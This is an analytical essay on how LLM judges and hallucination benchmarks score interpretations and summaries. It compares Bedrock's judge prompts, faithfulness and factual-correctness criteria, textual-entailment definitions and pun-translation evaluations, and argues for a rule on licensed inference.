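Claude 3.5 Sonnet is two years old, and Bedrock's list of judges now includes Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. AWS has since rewritten some of its prompts, but the changes don't resolve the question of inference. AWS's *Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet* repeats the earlier Faithfulness prompt word for word. The prompts for Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5 rephrase it but still don't mention inference.

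| Judge | Does inference count as faithful? | Correctness when there is no reference | Coherence when there is no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Not stated | Compare with a reference (none supplied) | "Yes" by default |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not stated | Judge whether the response is correct and accurate | "Yes" by default |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Not stated | Compare with a reference (none supplied) | "Yes" by default |
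| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not stated | Compare with a reference (none supplied) | "Yes" by default |

The newer Faithfulness wording adds that an evasive response without any information is faithful by default. This makes sense for a chatbot that declines to answer, but it gives full marks to an interpretation that contains no information.

The Correctness prompt for 3.7 Sonnet doesn't mention a reference. The judge has to assess a response as one would assess an answer to a math problem or a quiz question, which is an odd standard for interpreting a teacher but at least one the judge can apply. The prompts for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5 again mention the missing reference. Two researchers could both report "Bedrock Correctness" but have used different criteria because they picked different judges. Any difference between their results would mix the effects of the model and the prompt.

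### The two missing cells

The teacher-interview study has the same problem on a larger scale. It compares people using one rubric with a model using another, so its results can't show whether the rubric or the reader caused the disagreement. Laid out as a two-by-two table, the scores for excerpt 693 look like this:

| | Study's rubric | Bedrock's Faithfulness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 4.89 | ? |
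| LLM judge | ? | 2.00 |

The two known scores differ by 2.89 points, but the study doesn't show how much of that gap comes from the rubric and how much from the difference between people and the judge. If the judge had used the study's rubric and given the interpretation a 4.5, the change of rubric would account for 2.5 points and the difference between people and the judge for 0.39. If the judge had given it a 2.25, the rubric would account for 0.25 points and the difference between people and the judge for 2.64.

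The other empty cell matters too. The gap can also be split by asking what people would have given under Bedrock's prompt, and the two calculations needn't agree:

gap = (rubric effect for the judge) + (reader effect under the study's rubric)

gap = (rubric effect for people) + (reader effect under Bedrock's prompt)

For instance, people might hardly change their scores when they switch to Bedrock's prompt, because they assume obvious inferences are faithful, while the LLM judge changes its scores a lot. The rubric would then matter mostly for the judge, and it would be misleading to name either the rubric or the reader alone as the cause. Detecting this requires a crossed design, in which people and LLM judges score the same items under both rubrics.

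Filling the cells would have taken little work. AWS lets customers run their own criteria on either version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the authors could have given the judge their rubric and collected 180 scores, one for each of the 60 outputs on each of the three criteria. Having three people apply the Faithfulness prompt to the same outputs would have taken another 180 ratings, a third of the 540 the authors had already collected. Ideally these would be different people, since someone who has spent hours rewarding "implied intentions" may keep doing so under any prompt.

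The 4.89 is an average of scores for accuracy, nuance and coherence, so a third of it reflects how well the sentence reads. Even with a full table, a fair comparison would have to use the judge's average on the same three criteria, and the judge and the raters would have to see the same stretch of transcript.

### A test that changed the criterion

The nearest thing to this experiment comes from a different field. Researchers who build hallucination detectors need answers with reliable labels, and they often get the labels by comparing each answer with a short reference answer. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, showed how strongly such labels depend on the criterion. They contrast two ways of deciding whether an answer a contains a hallucination, given a set of reference answers R. A label of 1 means that it does:

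y_faith(a, R) = 1 if a contains a claim c such that R ⊭ c, and 0 otherwise

y_fact(a, R) = 1 if a contains a claim c such that R ⊨ ¬c, or such that c is verifiable and not true, and 0 otherwise

The first formula defines reference faithfulness and the second defines factual correctness. R ⊨ c means that the reference gives sufficient evidence for the claim, R ⊭ c means that it doesn't, and R ⊨ ¬c means that the reference contradicts the claim. A verifiable claim states something specific, such as a date, a name or a number.

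One of their questions is which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". A model answered that the river flows through Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. This counts as a hallucination under y_faith because the reference doesn't mention Victoria, but not under y_fact, because the addition is true. If the model had added a false founding date for Melbourne, both formulas would have given a 1, marking a hallucination.

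Three small models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) each answered the same 300 questions from three standard datasets. One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, checking outside sources where the reference wasn't enough. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed on 90% (κ = .81). The first annotator labelled 499 of the 900 answers as free of hallucinations.

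Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers under different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support, and it barred outside knowledge. The factual-correctness prompt specified that absence from the reference is not contradiction and that correct extra details are acceptable, followed by a series of yes/no questions for the judge to answer. The table averages κ over the three answering models and adds up the errors. A false positive is an acceptable answer that the judge called a hallucination, and a miss is a hallucination that the judge accepted.

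| Judge | κ, faithfulness prompt | κ, factual prompt | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | .19 | .72 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | .41 | .72 | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | .51 | .65 | 172 → 65 | 50 → 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | .72 | .74 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | .47 | .57 | 181 → 51 | 61 → 136 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .30 | .51 | 278 → 95 | 48 → 122 |
| Llama-3-8B | .29 | .33 | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 |

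GPT-5.4 rejected 76% of the acceptable answers with the faithfulness prompt and 15% of the same answers with the other prompt. The faithfulness prompt performed worst on the answers from Mistral-7B, where GPT-5.4 rejected 144 out of 147.

Under the factual prompt, all seven judges produced fewer false positives but missed more hallucinations. For most judges, the drop in false positives outweighed the extra misses. It did not for Llama-3-8B, whose κ fell on the answers of two of the three models. All seven judges had passed a check in which they applied the new rule to six simple cases, so a judge can evidently follow a rule on a clean example and still apply it badly to a long, messy answer.

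The two prompts differ in layout as well as in criterion, since only the factual one has a decision tree. To separate these, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a faithfulness prompt with a decision tree and a factual prompt without one, and ran GPT-5-mini on all four versions:

| | Short prompt | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Reference faithfulness | κ = .41, 266 false positives | κ = .31, 317 false positives |
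| Factual correctness | κ = .71, 60 false positives | κ = .74, 56 false positives |

Changing the criterion from faithfulness to factual raised κ by .31 for the short prompts and by .43 for the decision trees. Adding a decision tree made almost no difference under the factual criterion and reduced agreement under the faithfulness criterion, presumably because the judge applied the wrong rule more thoroughly. Adding structure to a prompt to fix poor agreement, without checking its criterion, may well move the judge's ratings further from the human ones.

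The factual prompts both accept true additions and drop the ban on outside knowledge, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. A judge could hardly tell whether an addition is true without using outside knowledge, so the result depends partly on how much the judge knows. That may be one reason the smallest judges missed so many false details.

A further test examined whether the extra material caused the false positives. GPT-5.6 Sol deleted everything except the core answer from 140 answers that both annotators had accepted. Two of the shortened answers failed a human check, which left 138. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini rejected 73 of the original answers and 32 of the shortened ones. After the deletions, it accepted 45 answers it had previously rejected and rejected 4 it had previously accepted. The additions therefore caused more than half of the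 false positives, but the judge still rejected almost a quarter of the correct answers after they were shortened.

More than a quarter of the 900 answers broke off at a length limit, much as Gemini's interpretations did in the teacher-interview study. Agreement was lower on these answers, but changing the criterion raised it there too. GPT-5-mini's κ rose from .25 to .53 on the cut-off answers and from .51 to .80 on the complete ones.

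### Two strong judges, one prompt

The two strongest judges in the test gave surprisingly different results with the same faithfulness prompt, which says only that the reference must support each claim. GPT-5.4 rejected 76% of the acceptable answers and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 17%. With the factual prompt, which states whether a true addition counts as an error, their rejection rates were much closer, at 15% and 11%.

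Valjakka and colleagues used a simple entailment model to check whether the reference entails the answer, which is about as close to a purely literal standard as an automatic method gets. The model rejected 94% of the acceptable answers. GPT-5.4 came fairly close to that rate under the faithfulness prompt, while Opus 4.7 was far below it.

The human labels reflect factual correctness, so they can't establish that Opus 4.7 is the better judge of faithfulness. The faithfulness prompt told the judges to treat unsupported claims as hallucinations and not to use outside knowledge. GPT-5.4 may have followed these instructions, while Opus 4.7 may have drifted towards a more sensible rule that wasn't in the prompt. The authors don't identify the mechanism and say they are not ranking the models. Determining which judge applied the faithfulness criterion more accurately would require human labels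 based on that criterion, which the authors leave to future work.

This study covers three of the four cells in the two-by-two table, one more than the teacher-interview study, with the judges under both criteria and people under one. Its results show that the criterion can create a very large gap between people and a judge, and that matching the criteria can close most of it. With the factual prompt, the best judges agreed with the main annotator at a κ of about .72 to .74, not far below the .81 between the two humans.

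### From facts to interpretations

This makes the written criterion a plausible explanation for the teacher-interview results. If people and a judge received different rules, even large and systematic differences between their judgments are weak evidence that they read differently. But for several reasons, this explanation can't be applied directly to the interview results.

The faithfulness prompt in the experiment stated a strict rule, whereas Bedrock's prompt states no such rule and even allows outside knowledge for some tasks. The effect of Bedrock's prompt could therefore be much smaller, and the contrast between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 suggests that it could vary a lot between judges. The leniency of a much later Claude model is no basis for conclusions about Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

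The additions also play different roles in the answer. In the river example, the core answer is "Melbourne", and the remark about Victoria can be removed without loss. In "The interviewer is astonished by how much", the inference is the answer, so deleting it would leave nothing to score. A one-word reference also omits nearly every true fact about Melbourne, so a fact's absence from it proves very little. The lack of any basis for an idea in an hour-long interview is a much better reason to doubt that the teacher meant it.

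Above all, the factual prompt works because a true addition can be looked up. There is no encyclopedia entry on what a teacher meant by "Some of the students passed." Applied to that remark, the factual rule would accept "Not all of the students passed", as it should, but it would probably also accept "The exam was badly designed". The remark doesn't contradict that claim, and it is too vague to count as a specific detail that someone could prove false. A rule for interpretation has to put the burden of proof the other way round:

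y_interp(a, S) = 1 if a contains a claim c such that S ⊨ ¬c, or such that S and its context do not license c, and 0 otherwise

Here S is the source, and a label of 1 means the interpretation contains an error. The formula differs from y_faith only in what counts as support, which Bedrock's Faithfulness prompt does not define.

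## When a sound inference is scored as an error

A common way to check faithfulness is to split an output into separate claims, test whether the source supports each one, and report the share that are supported. This makes it easy to see which claims lowered the score, but a licensed inference can be lost during either the split or the test.

### Counting claims

Suppose a teacher says in an interview, "We used the app for two weeks. It marked half their right answers wrong. We're back on paper." A model interprets this as "After two weeks the teacher went back to paper because the app kept marking right answers wrong, and no longer trusts it." A checker applying a literal standard might produce this table:

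| Claim | Basis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The class used the app for two weeks. | Stated | Supported |
| The app marked right answers wrong. | Stated | Supported |
| The class has gone back to paper. | Stated | Supported |
| The wrong marks were the reason for going back. | Implied cause | Unsupported |
| The teacher no longer trusts the app. | Implied attitude | Unsupported |

Three claims out of five pass, so the score is 0.6. The teacher never says "because", but the complaint about wrong marks would be out of place between the other two remarks if it were unrelated to the change. This is an ordinary implicature, which the teacher could cancel by adding "but only because the licence ran out". Inferring the loss of trust takes a slightly longer step, but it's still a fair interpretation.

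A second model that lists only the three stated facts scores 1.0, even though it leaves out the teacher's point. A third model lists the same three facts and adds that the head teacher cancelled the licence and that the teacher is thinking of changing careers. It scores 0.6, the same as the first model, although it made up both additions.

If an output has n claims, of which k are licensed inferences and the rest are stated, its score is (n − k)/n. A model can therefore raise its score by padding its output with stated facts. Adding three to the first interpretation would raise its score from 0.6 to 0.75 without improving the interpretation. Under the stricter rule that Valjakka and colleagues call reference faithfulness, a single unsupported claim fails the whole answer, so padding doesn't help, and the first and third models both fail.

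A checker can also drop the causal link before testing it. If it splits the first interpretation at "because", it gets two supported claims, one about going back to paper and one about wrong marks, but no claim connecting them. The inference then neither lowers nor raises the model's score, and a model that got the cause backwards could end up with the same list of claims.

Bedrock's Faithfulness judge skips the splitting and picks a single label for the whole answer, but it is still estimating a proportion.

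A two-way label groups very different claims together. "The class still uses the app every day" and "The teacher no longer trusts the app" are both labeled "unsupported", though only the first contradicts the teacher. A third label for contradictions would separate these two, but would still group the loss of trust with the made-up career change. Splitting the output into smaller claims wouldn't help because, as Valjakka and colleagues also note, it changes the unit of evaluation but not the criterion.

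A finer rating scale helps only if the final results keep its distinctions. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations in summaries of novels, notes that such summaries require inferring implicit information from dialogue and events. It rates consistency from 0 to 5, but then counts scores of 0 to 2 as hallucinated and scores of 3 to 5 as acceptable. None of its eight hallucination types is specifically for inferences that go too far.

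### The dispute over textual entailment

Researchers were already arguing about where to draw this line in 2005, when computer systems in the first Recognizing Textual Entailment challenge had to decide whether one short text followed from another. Ido Dagan and colleagues, who designed the task, counted a text as following if a typical reader with common knowledge of language and the world would infer that it was most likely true. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) quotes the instructions to annotators, which required the first text to entail the second fully "in principle" but also required annotators to accept inferences that were "very probable (but not completely certain)".

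*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) recounts the argument that followed. Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch wanted a more precise definition that limited how much world knowledge could count and clearly distinguished entailments from implicatures. Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that the task should feel natural to untrained annotators, and that systems should model the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures. The abstract for his talk *Robust Textual Inference* (Manning, 2006) describes the goal as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would". Both sides preferred the word "inference" to "entailment".

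Both had a point, since a precise definition may be impractical to apply and a natural one may be too vague for anyone to know what a label means. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski write that the field never formally settled the matter but clearly drifted towards Manning's side, and the large datasets that followed favored natural judgments over detailed guidelines.

As a result, "entailment" in language processing usually doesn't mean what it means in logic. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that entailment labels rest on what typical annotators take to follow from a text, and that some supposed entailments are really implicatures. Valjakka and colleagues used an entailment model trained on datasets of this general kind as a strict baseline. It was very strict in their test, but it had learned what "entails" means from labelled examples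 rather than from a logical definition.

Two examples from the challenges show roughly when the annotators let an inference draw on outside knowledge. One text describes Boris Becker as a former professional tennis player for Germany. The official answer is that it doesn't entail "Boris Becker is a Wimbledon champion", even though that claim is true and many readers know it. Another text describes Yemen as an Arab, Islamic and independent state, and officially it does entail that Yemen's national language is Arabic. Both conclusions depend on outside knowledge, but the word "Arab" gives the reader a reason to conclude something about the language. Nothing in the text about Becker points to Wimbledon, so a reader who adds the title is remembering it rather than inferring it from the text.

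A pragmatic standard can also be stricter than logic. The fifth challenge's guidelines reject "27 people died in a train accident" as a consequence of a text saying that 30 people were killed. Logically, if 30 people died, then 27 did, but readers take "27 people died" to mean only 27. A judge that checked for strict entailment would accept this misleading statement.

### The "generic hearer"

Google researchers later tried to give annotators a simple test for whether a source supports a statement. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) called their framework Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Under AIS, a statement s is attributable to a source P if a "generic hearer" would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence.

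Before applying the test, the annotator works out what the statement means in context. If a chatbot has been discussing George Harrison's first solo album and then says "he was 25 years old", the statement to check is that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A source that gives only his date of birth and the month of release passes, because a hearer can do the subtraction. Another example, presented as a hard case, gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films and asks about the trilogy's total, 558 minutes. The hearer has to add three numbers and know that these three films make up the trilogy.

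AIS therefore allows some inference, but its generic hearer resembles Dagan's typical reader, and the definition doesn't specify the level of confidence required. The instructions were tighter, requiring annotators to apply the test strictly, make no assumptions beyond what the text conveys, and accept an output only if they could directly infer every part of it. Two research teams could both report AIS scores after choosing quite different levels of confidence.

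Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that annotators' culture and expertise affect their judgments. They asked five people to judge each output and took the majority answer. This makes the scores less dependent on one person's background, but it can't remove the effects of a shared background, and all the annotators came from one team of nine in Hyderabad. A single unattributable detail was also enough to fail a whole output.

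The test handles the exam example from the first section well. Most people would accept "According to the teacher, not all of the students passed" and reject "According to the teacher, the exam was badly designed". It works less well for attitudes. "According to the interviewer, the interviewer is astonished" sounds as if the interviewer in excerpt 693 reported being astonished, when they only showed it. An annotator could reject that sentence just for its awkward wording. Rashkin and colleagues designed AIS for statements about the external world, so this problem is more a reason to adapt the framework for interviews than a flaw in it.

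### "Their son"

Large language models made the boundary problem harder to ignore because their summaries contained more inferences. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) compared summaries of everyday conversations by two models from 2023, GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, with those by BART, an older and much smaller model. Two linguists marked every passage in the newer models' summaries that conflicted with the conversation or lacked sufficient evidence. One author then sorted the errors into types.

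About 38% of the newer models' errors were labeled circumstantial inferences, conclusions that the conversation makes plausible but doesn't directly support, compared with 1% of BART's. Because these are shares of errors, they can rise when other errors become rarer. That can't explain much of this increase, since BART's summaries contained errors less often than Alpaca's did. A more serious problem is that BART's errors came from earlier benchmarks with different annotators, who may have accepted more inferences.

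In the paper's main example, Greg tells Betsy that he has to work late. She asks about Johnny, he asks her to pick Johnny up, and it turns out that Tuesdays are Greg's days at the kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", which counts as an error. Greg and Betsy are most likely his parents, since they share the kindergarten run and one calls the other "honey", though Johnny could be a nephew or a foster child. Ferracane and colleagues explain such gaps in the evidence with Grice's maxim of Quantity. Greg and Betsy both know who Johnny is, so neither has any reason to mention it.

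This explanation applies to much conversation, including interviews. The more background two speakers share, the less they say explicitly and the more a reader has to infer. A literal standard therefore penalizes interpretations most when the speakers know each other or their subject well.

The category also includes weaker inferences. In another conversation, Peyton asks Cameron to bring a video game and Cameron answers, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary calls Peyton a daughter. The authors find this plausible, but people also call their spouses "honey", and adults play video games. The evidence for "their son" is clearly stronger, yet both inferences get the same label.

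Ferracane and colleagues also found that existing automatic error detectors often missed circumstantial inferences. The human annotators were stricter than the software, the reverse of the pattern in the low scores for excerpts 693 and 86. These annotators were linguists who had been instructed to mark anything that lacked evidence, so here too the written criterion may matter more than who applies it.

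### VeriGray and FaithBench

In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) used more than two labels to judge whether sources supported their summaries. They objected that AIS's generic hearer doesn't exist, and that guidelines rarely specify how much outside knowledge an annotator may use. One of their source articles says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Only a reader who knows that the Masters winner gets a green jacket would consider the summary fully supported.

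Their benchmark, VeriGray, covers 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. In the definitions below, D is the source document, E is external world knowledge, s is the sentence, and ⊨ means "logically implies".

| Class | Definition | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, and D contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in s | 61% |
| Implicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, but s is not Explicitly-Supported | 13% |
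| Out-Dependent | D ⊭ s, but D and E together ⊨ s | 9% |
| Fabricated | D ⊭ s and D ⊭ ¬s, and D and E together ⊭ s | 12% |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | about 3% |
| Ambiguous | Different readings of s or D lead to different classes | under 1% |

The small remainder consists of sentences with no factual content, such as an offer to help further.

For some models, the error rate depends heavily on whether unclear sentences count as errors. Annotators labelled about 6% of GPT-5's sentences as fabricated or contradicting and another 16% as Out-Dependent or Ambiguous. Counting the second group as errors would raise GPT-5's error rate from about 6% to about 22%.

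The Out-Dependent class is useful and fairly reproducible because annotators had to cite a reliable web page for the missing fact. But they could cite no web page showing that Johnny is Greg and Betsy's son, and general knowledge about kindergartens makes this likely without logically implying it. The definitions therefore class "their son" as Fabricated, along with pure inventions. The teacher's loss of trust in the app is Fabricated for the same reason.

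It's less clear where "Not all of the students passed" belongs. Ding and colleagues exclude pragmatic knowledge of language from E and treat it as part of the document's own background. A reader could therefore use it to infer "not all" from "some" and call the result Implicitly-Supported. But that class also requires logical implication, and the teacher could cancel the inference without contradiction. The formulas don't resolve this, so the annotator would have to decide.

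Ding and colleagues tested how well automatic detectors matched the human labels. They first set aside the unclear sentences and tested only whether detectors could tell faithful sentences from unfaithful ones. They measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful sentences accepted and the share of unfaithful sentences caught.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Unfaithful sentences caught | Flagged sentences that were unfaithful |
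|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with retrieved web pages | 83.6% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3% | 64.7% | 68.1% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 60.8% | 25.7% | 55.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.4% | 21.3% | 90.1% |

These figures imply that GPT-5 accepted 94% of the faithful sentences. About 18% of the faithful sentences are Implicitly-Supported, so even if every sentence GPT-5 wrongly rejected was one of these, it must have accepted roughly two-thirds of them. It did not reject content merely for being implicit, at least when logic alone was enough to derive it. Its scores may be slightly too high, because GPT-5 was one of the five models that Ding and colleagues used to find labels to recheck.

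Every general-purpose model that Ding and colleagues prompted did badly on the unclear classes. The models recognized few of the Out-Dependent sentences and labelled most of them as faithful. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models may not detect when they are using their own knowledge. Giving GPT-5 the web pages made it right more often when it labelled a sentence Out-Dependent, but it still missed about as many of these sentences. The models also missed most of the Ambiguous sentences, though few were available to test.

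The models did better at identifying the easy cases. Accepting only the sentences that GPT-5 with web pages placed in the safest classes would let more than 60% of the material through without human review, and under 4% of that accepted material would be unfaithful. People would still have to check the rest, which contains the inferences.

VeriGray took its documents from *FaithBench* (2024), which had also tried to describe intermediate cases by adding the labels "benign" and "questionable" to the usual two. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes benign content as absent from the article but supported by world knowledge, and questionable content as unclear. FaithBench's own definition of "benign", which Ding and colleagues quote, also covers common sense and logical reasoning, and describes the content as "acceptable or welcomed" by a reader.

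This wording would cover "their son", which VeriGray's formulas can't. It comes much closer to describing a licensed inference because it depends on what a reader would accept. But it also makes agreement harder, and FaithBench's annotators agreed poorly on both middle labels. Ding and colleagues list four cases they think FaithBench's annotators got wrong. In one, an article mentions the 46th year of the Booker Prize and the summary gives the year as 2014. All the annotators labeled this consistent, though working out the date requires outside knowledge.

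Detectors were only about 50% accurate on FaithBench. The benchmark uses articles chosen because detectors had often disagreed on them, so we can infer little from this figure about accuracy on ordinary summaries.

### When a strict standard is better

A strict standard is appropriate for some tasks. Valjakka and colleagues' experiment showed how badly it can misjudge correct answers, but they say that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries and for answers based on retrieved documents. Users reading these want to know what the document contains, and can't tell which parts the model added.

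Medical notes are the clearest case. Ferracane and colleagues give the example of a summary that infers from a discussion of blood sugar that the patient has diabetes. The inference may be quite likely, but the conversation could also be about a screening test, a side effect of steroids or a relative's illness. The next doctor who reads "has diabetes" in the record may treat it as an established diagnosis without seeing the conversation, so a mistake here does much more harm than wrongly calling Johnny a son.

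Suppose a correct inference benefits the reader by b and a wrong one harms the reader by c. Including an inference then helps on average only if its probability of being correct is above c/(b + c). If the benefit and harm are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If the harm is 49 times the benefit, the threshold is 0.98. The AIS definition allows for different thresholds through its "chosen level of confidence", but someone has to choose the level for each task.

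Interview research is somewhere in between. Saying that an anonymous teacher distrusts an app rarely hurts anyone, but saying that someone distrusts the head teacher might, if colleagues could recognize that person. A researcher may also want a strict check for one purpose, such as verifying quotations, and a looser one for judging interpretations of the same transcript.

### What makes an inference licensed

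Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, use a raffle to show that high probability isn't enough to justify an inference. If John bought one of a million tickets, he almost certainly lost, but a text that says only that he entered doesn't tell the reader that he lost. The 2005 guidelines would apparently have accepted the conclusion that he lost, since it is "very probable".

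Korman and colleagues say that a text entails a statement for a particular group if a typical member of that group would be justified in inferring it. The group matters because readers know different things. A New Zealander who reads that someone is from Tauranga can infer that the person is from New Zealand, but many other readers can't. Korman and colleagues also reject the idea that a reader must be likely to draw the inference. "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" supports the conclusion that Charles has no extreme fear of bathing, though hardly anyone would think of it.

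This suggests that graders can treat an inference as licensed if a reader with the intended audience's knowledge can point to something in the source or its context that favors it over the obvious alternatives. The teacher complains about wrong marks and never mentions an expired licence, which favors the marks as the reason for going back to paper. Nothing in "Some of the students passed" favors a bad exam over a lazy class. In the raffle, the only evidence is the odds, which are the same for every ticket, including the winning one.

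Korman and colleagues' test allows inferences only from the proposition a text expresses, not from its wording. The restriction is meant to stop readers of "All your base are belong to us" from counting "the author is not a native English speaker" as something the text supports. It works poorly for interviews, where the wording is often the best evidence of an attitude. Adding "oh my god" to "that's a lot" barely changes the proposition, but it can show how the speaker feels. A rule for interviews therefore has to admit wording as evidence and exclude in some other way conclusions about the speaker that the speaker wasn't trying to convey. It helps to ask, as Grice does, what the speaker was getting at, but a sigh or a slip of the tongue can reveal an attitude the speaker didn't mean to convey.

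More context can also reverse the judgment of whether a conclusion is supported. On its own, "Bill is so responsible" supports the conclusion that Bill is responsible, but the remark is sarcastic when the sentence before it is "He was late because he had forgotten to set his alarm again." A checker that retrieves only the best-matching sentence for each claim will miss this context and treat the remark as literal.

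A chain of reasonable steps can lead to an unreasonable conclusion. Korman and colleagues show this with a long mathematical proof in which each line follows easily from the one before, but no ordinary reader could get from the axioms to the theorem. In a chain of interpretations, each step also adds doubt. From the teacher's statement that the app marked answers wrong, a reader might infer that the teacher distrusts the app, then that the teacher distrusts educational software, and then that the teacher opposes the school's plan to buy more of it. If each of these three inferences had a 90% chance of being right given the one before, the conclusion would have a chance of about 73%, and the later inferences are much less likely to be right than that 90% assumes. A checker therefore has to test the last claim against what the teacher said, not against the claim before it.

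## When staying on topic earns full marks

The undeserved high scores that Han and colleagues reported are harder to explain by strictness. In excerpts 153 and 710, the judge gave full marks to interpretations that the human raters thought were poor. A judge applying a literal standard would have had good reason to mark both down.

### Excerpts 153 and 710

In excerpt 153, the judge accepted "extensive experience as an educator" as a faithful reading of "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", although it had marked down a reading of astonishment in excerpt 693 because the astonishment was not explicitly stated. A strict literalist would have rejected both readings. The accepted reading and the fragment are both about teaching, which suggests that the judge was matching topics.

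The full text may have supported the claim. The study shortened both the excerpt and the interpretation for printing, and the missing words could have included the number of years the teacher had taught. But the raters could consult the transcript, and they still scored the interpretation very low. Its nine ratings averaged 2.22, for a total of 20 points. If all three raters gave this clear sentence a 4 for coherence, their six ratings for accuracy and nuance add up to 8, an average of 1.33. Such low ratings would be odd if the teacher had just mentioned twenty years in the classroom. The claim could also be true of the teacher without being what this remark conveyed.

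The judge may instead have accepted anything the excerpt didn't contradict, as its Faithfulness prompt allows for some tasks. A researcher could check this by giving the judge the same excerpt with the interpretation "The speaker describes extensive experience as a beekeeper", which the excerpt doesn't contradict either. If the judge accepts this interpretation, it is only checking for contradictions. If it rejects "beekeeper" but accepts "educator", it is responding to the topic.

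The line in excerpt 710 is "So we're talking about a PD that", and the interpretation is "The interviewee discusses professional development". The interpretation gets the topic exactly right but may name the wrong speaker. The line sounds like an interviewer introducing a subject, though a teacher might also say it to check what the question was about. If the interviewer said it, a literal standard should easily catch the error. The judge could probably have checked who was speaking, because the excerpts printed at greater length in the paper have speaker labels.

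Neither score deserves much weight, because full marks were normal. Correctness has no score between 3 and 5, so Qwen's average of 4.963 means at least 98% of its interpretations got a 5. For GPT-5.1, the share was at least 94%. The judge seems to have deducted points only when it noticed something wrong, and it may have missed problems for several reasons. The criterion may have no penalty for saying little. The judge may treat a well-formed answer as correct, or take shared vocabulary as evidence of shared meaning. Researchers have tested versions of these explanations on other tasks.

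### Translations that lose the joke

A fluent, accurate translation of a pun can still lose the joke. *Puns Lost in Translation* (Ermakova, Kuzmin and Kamps, 2026) examined whether LLM judges notice when this happens. One of its English puns is "Chips vendors don't get the dough unless their products sell." A French version with "ne gagnent pas d'argent" (don't earn money) keeps the meaning but loses the joke. Another version keeps a pun by using "ne gagnent pas leur croûte", because "croûte" means a crust and, informally, a living.

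Their most detailed comparison covers 307 puns. Each has a professional translation that preserves the wordplay, a literal machine translation from a 2023 competition, and a translation by DSGT, the best system from the 2025 competition. French speakers counted a translation as successful if it kept the meaning and contained wordplay. Some literal translations succeeded because the same pun works in both languages.

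The judges saw the English and the French and answered whether the French was a good translation. Separately, they saw only the French and answered whether it was wordplay. The table gives the share of "yes" answers, with the human verdicts on success and wordplay in the first row.

| | Good: professional | Good: literal | Wordplay: professional | Wordplay: literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 36% | 100% | 37% |
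| Gemini 3 Flash | 42% | 27% | 96% | 86% |
| GPT-5.1 | 35% | 22% | 87% | 74% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43% | 44% | 97% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 3% | 88% | 81% |

People separated the professional translations from the literal ones by 64 percentage points, compared with 15 for Gemini and 13 for GPT-5.1. The two small models didn't separate them at all. The LLM judges rejected most of the professional translations as well as the literal ones. Their mistake was to treat the two groups almost alike rather than to prefer the literal ones.

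The models were far too generous on the wordplay question. Ermakova and colleagues suggest that they may have assumed a translated pun is still a pun. But the printed prompt for this question doesn't include the English sentence, so the judge had no source to rely on. Their other suggestion, that models tend to go along with whatever a question implies, fits better. They asked Gemini to explain why a sentence about a learning curve turning into a circle was a pun, and also why the same sentence was not a pun, and it gave an explanation each time. The form of the jokes may also have misled the judges, since a literal translation of "Old photographers never die, they just lose their focus" still looks like a joke.

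The clearest evidence about missing penalties comes from GEMBA-MQM, a method in which a language model lists a translation's errors. The method deducts 25 points for each critical error, 5 for each major error and 1 for each minor error, then converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100. Its list of error types has no entry for lost wordplay. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the professional translations scored 57.4 and the literal ones 52.7. That gap is about 1.2 penalty points per sentence on the original scale, or roughly one minor error, although the literal translations lost the joke in most of the sentences. The gap was almost the same with Gemini.

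However, GEMBA-MQM gave its highest scores, 74.9 with GPT-5.1 and 82.0 with Gemini, to DSGT, whose translations were often not literal, so it doesn't simply reward literal translation. People judged 77% of DSGT's translations successful, so they should have scored above the literal translations but below the professional ones. Ermakova and colleagues suspect that the LLM judges favor machine-generated text. The word-overlap metric BLEU instead scored DSGT too low, ranking it well below the literal translations.

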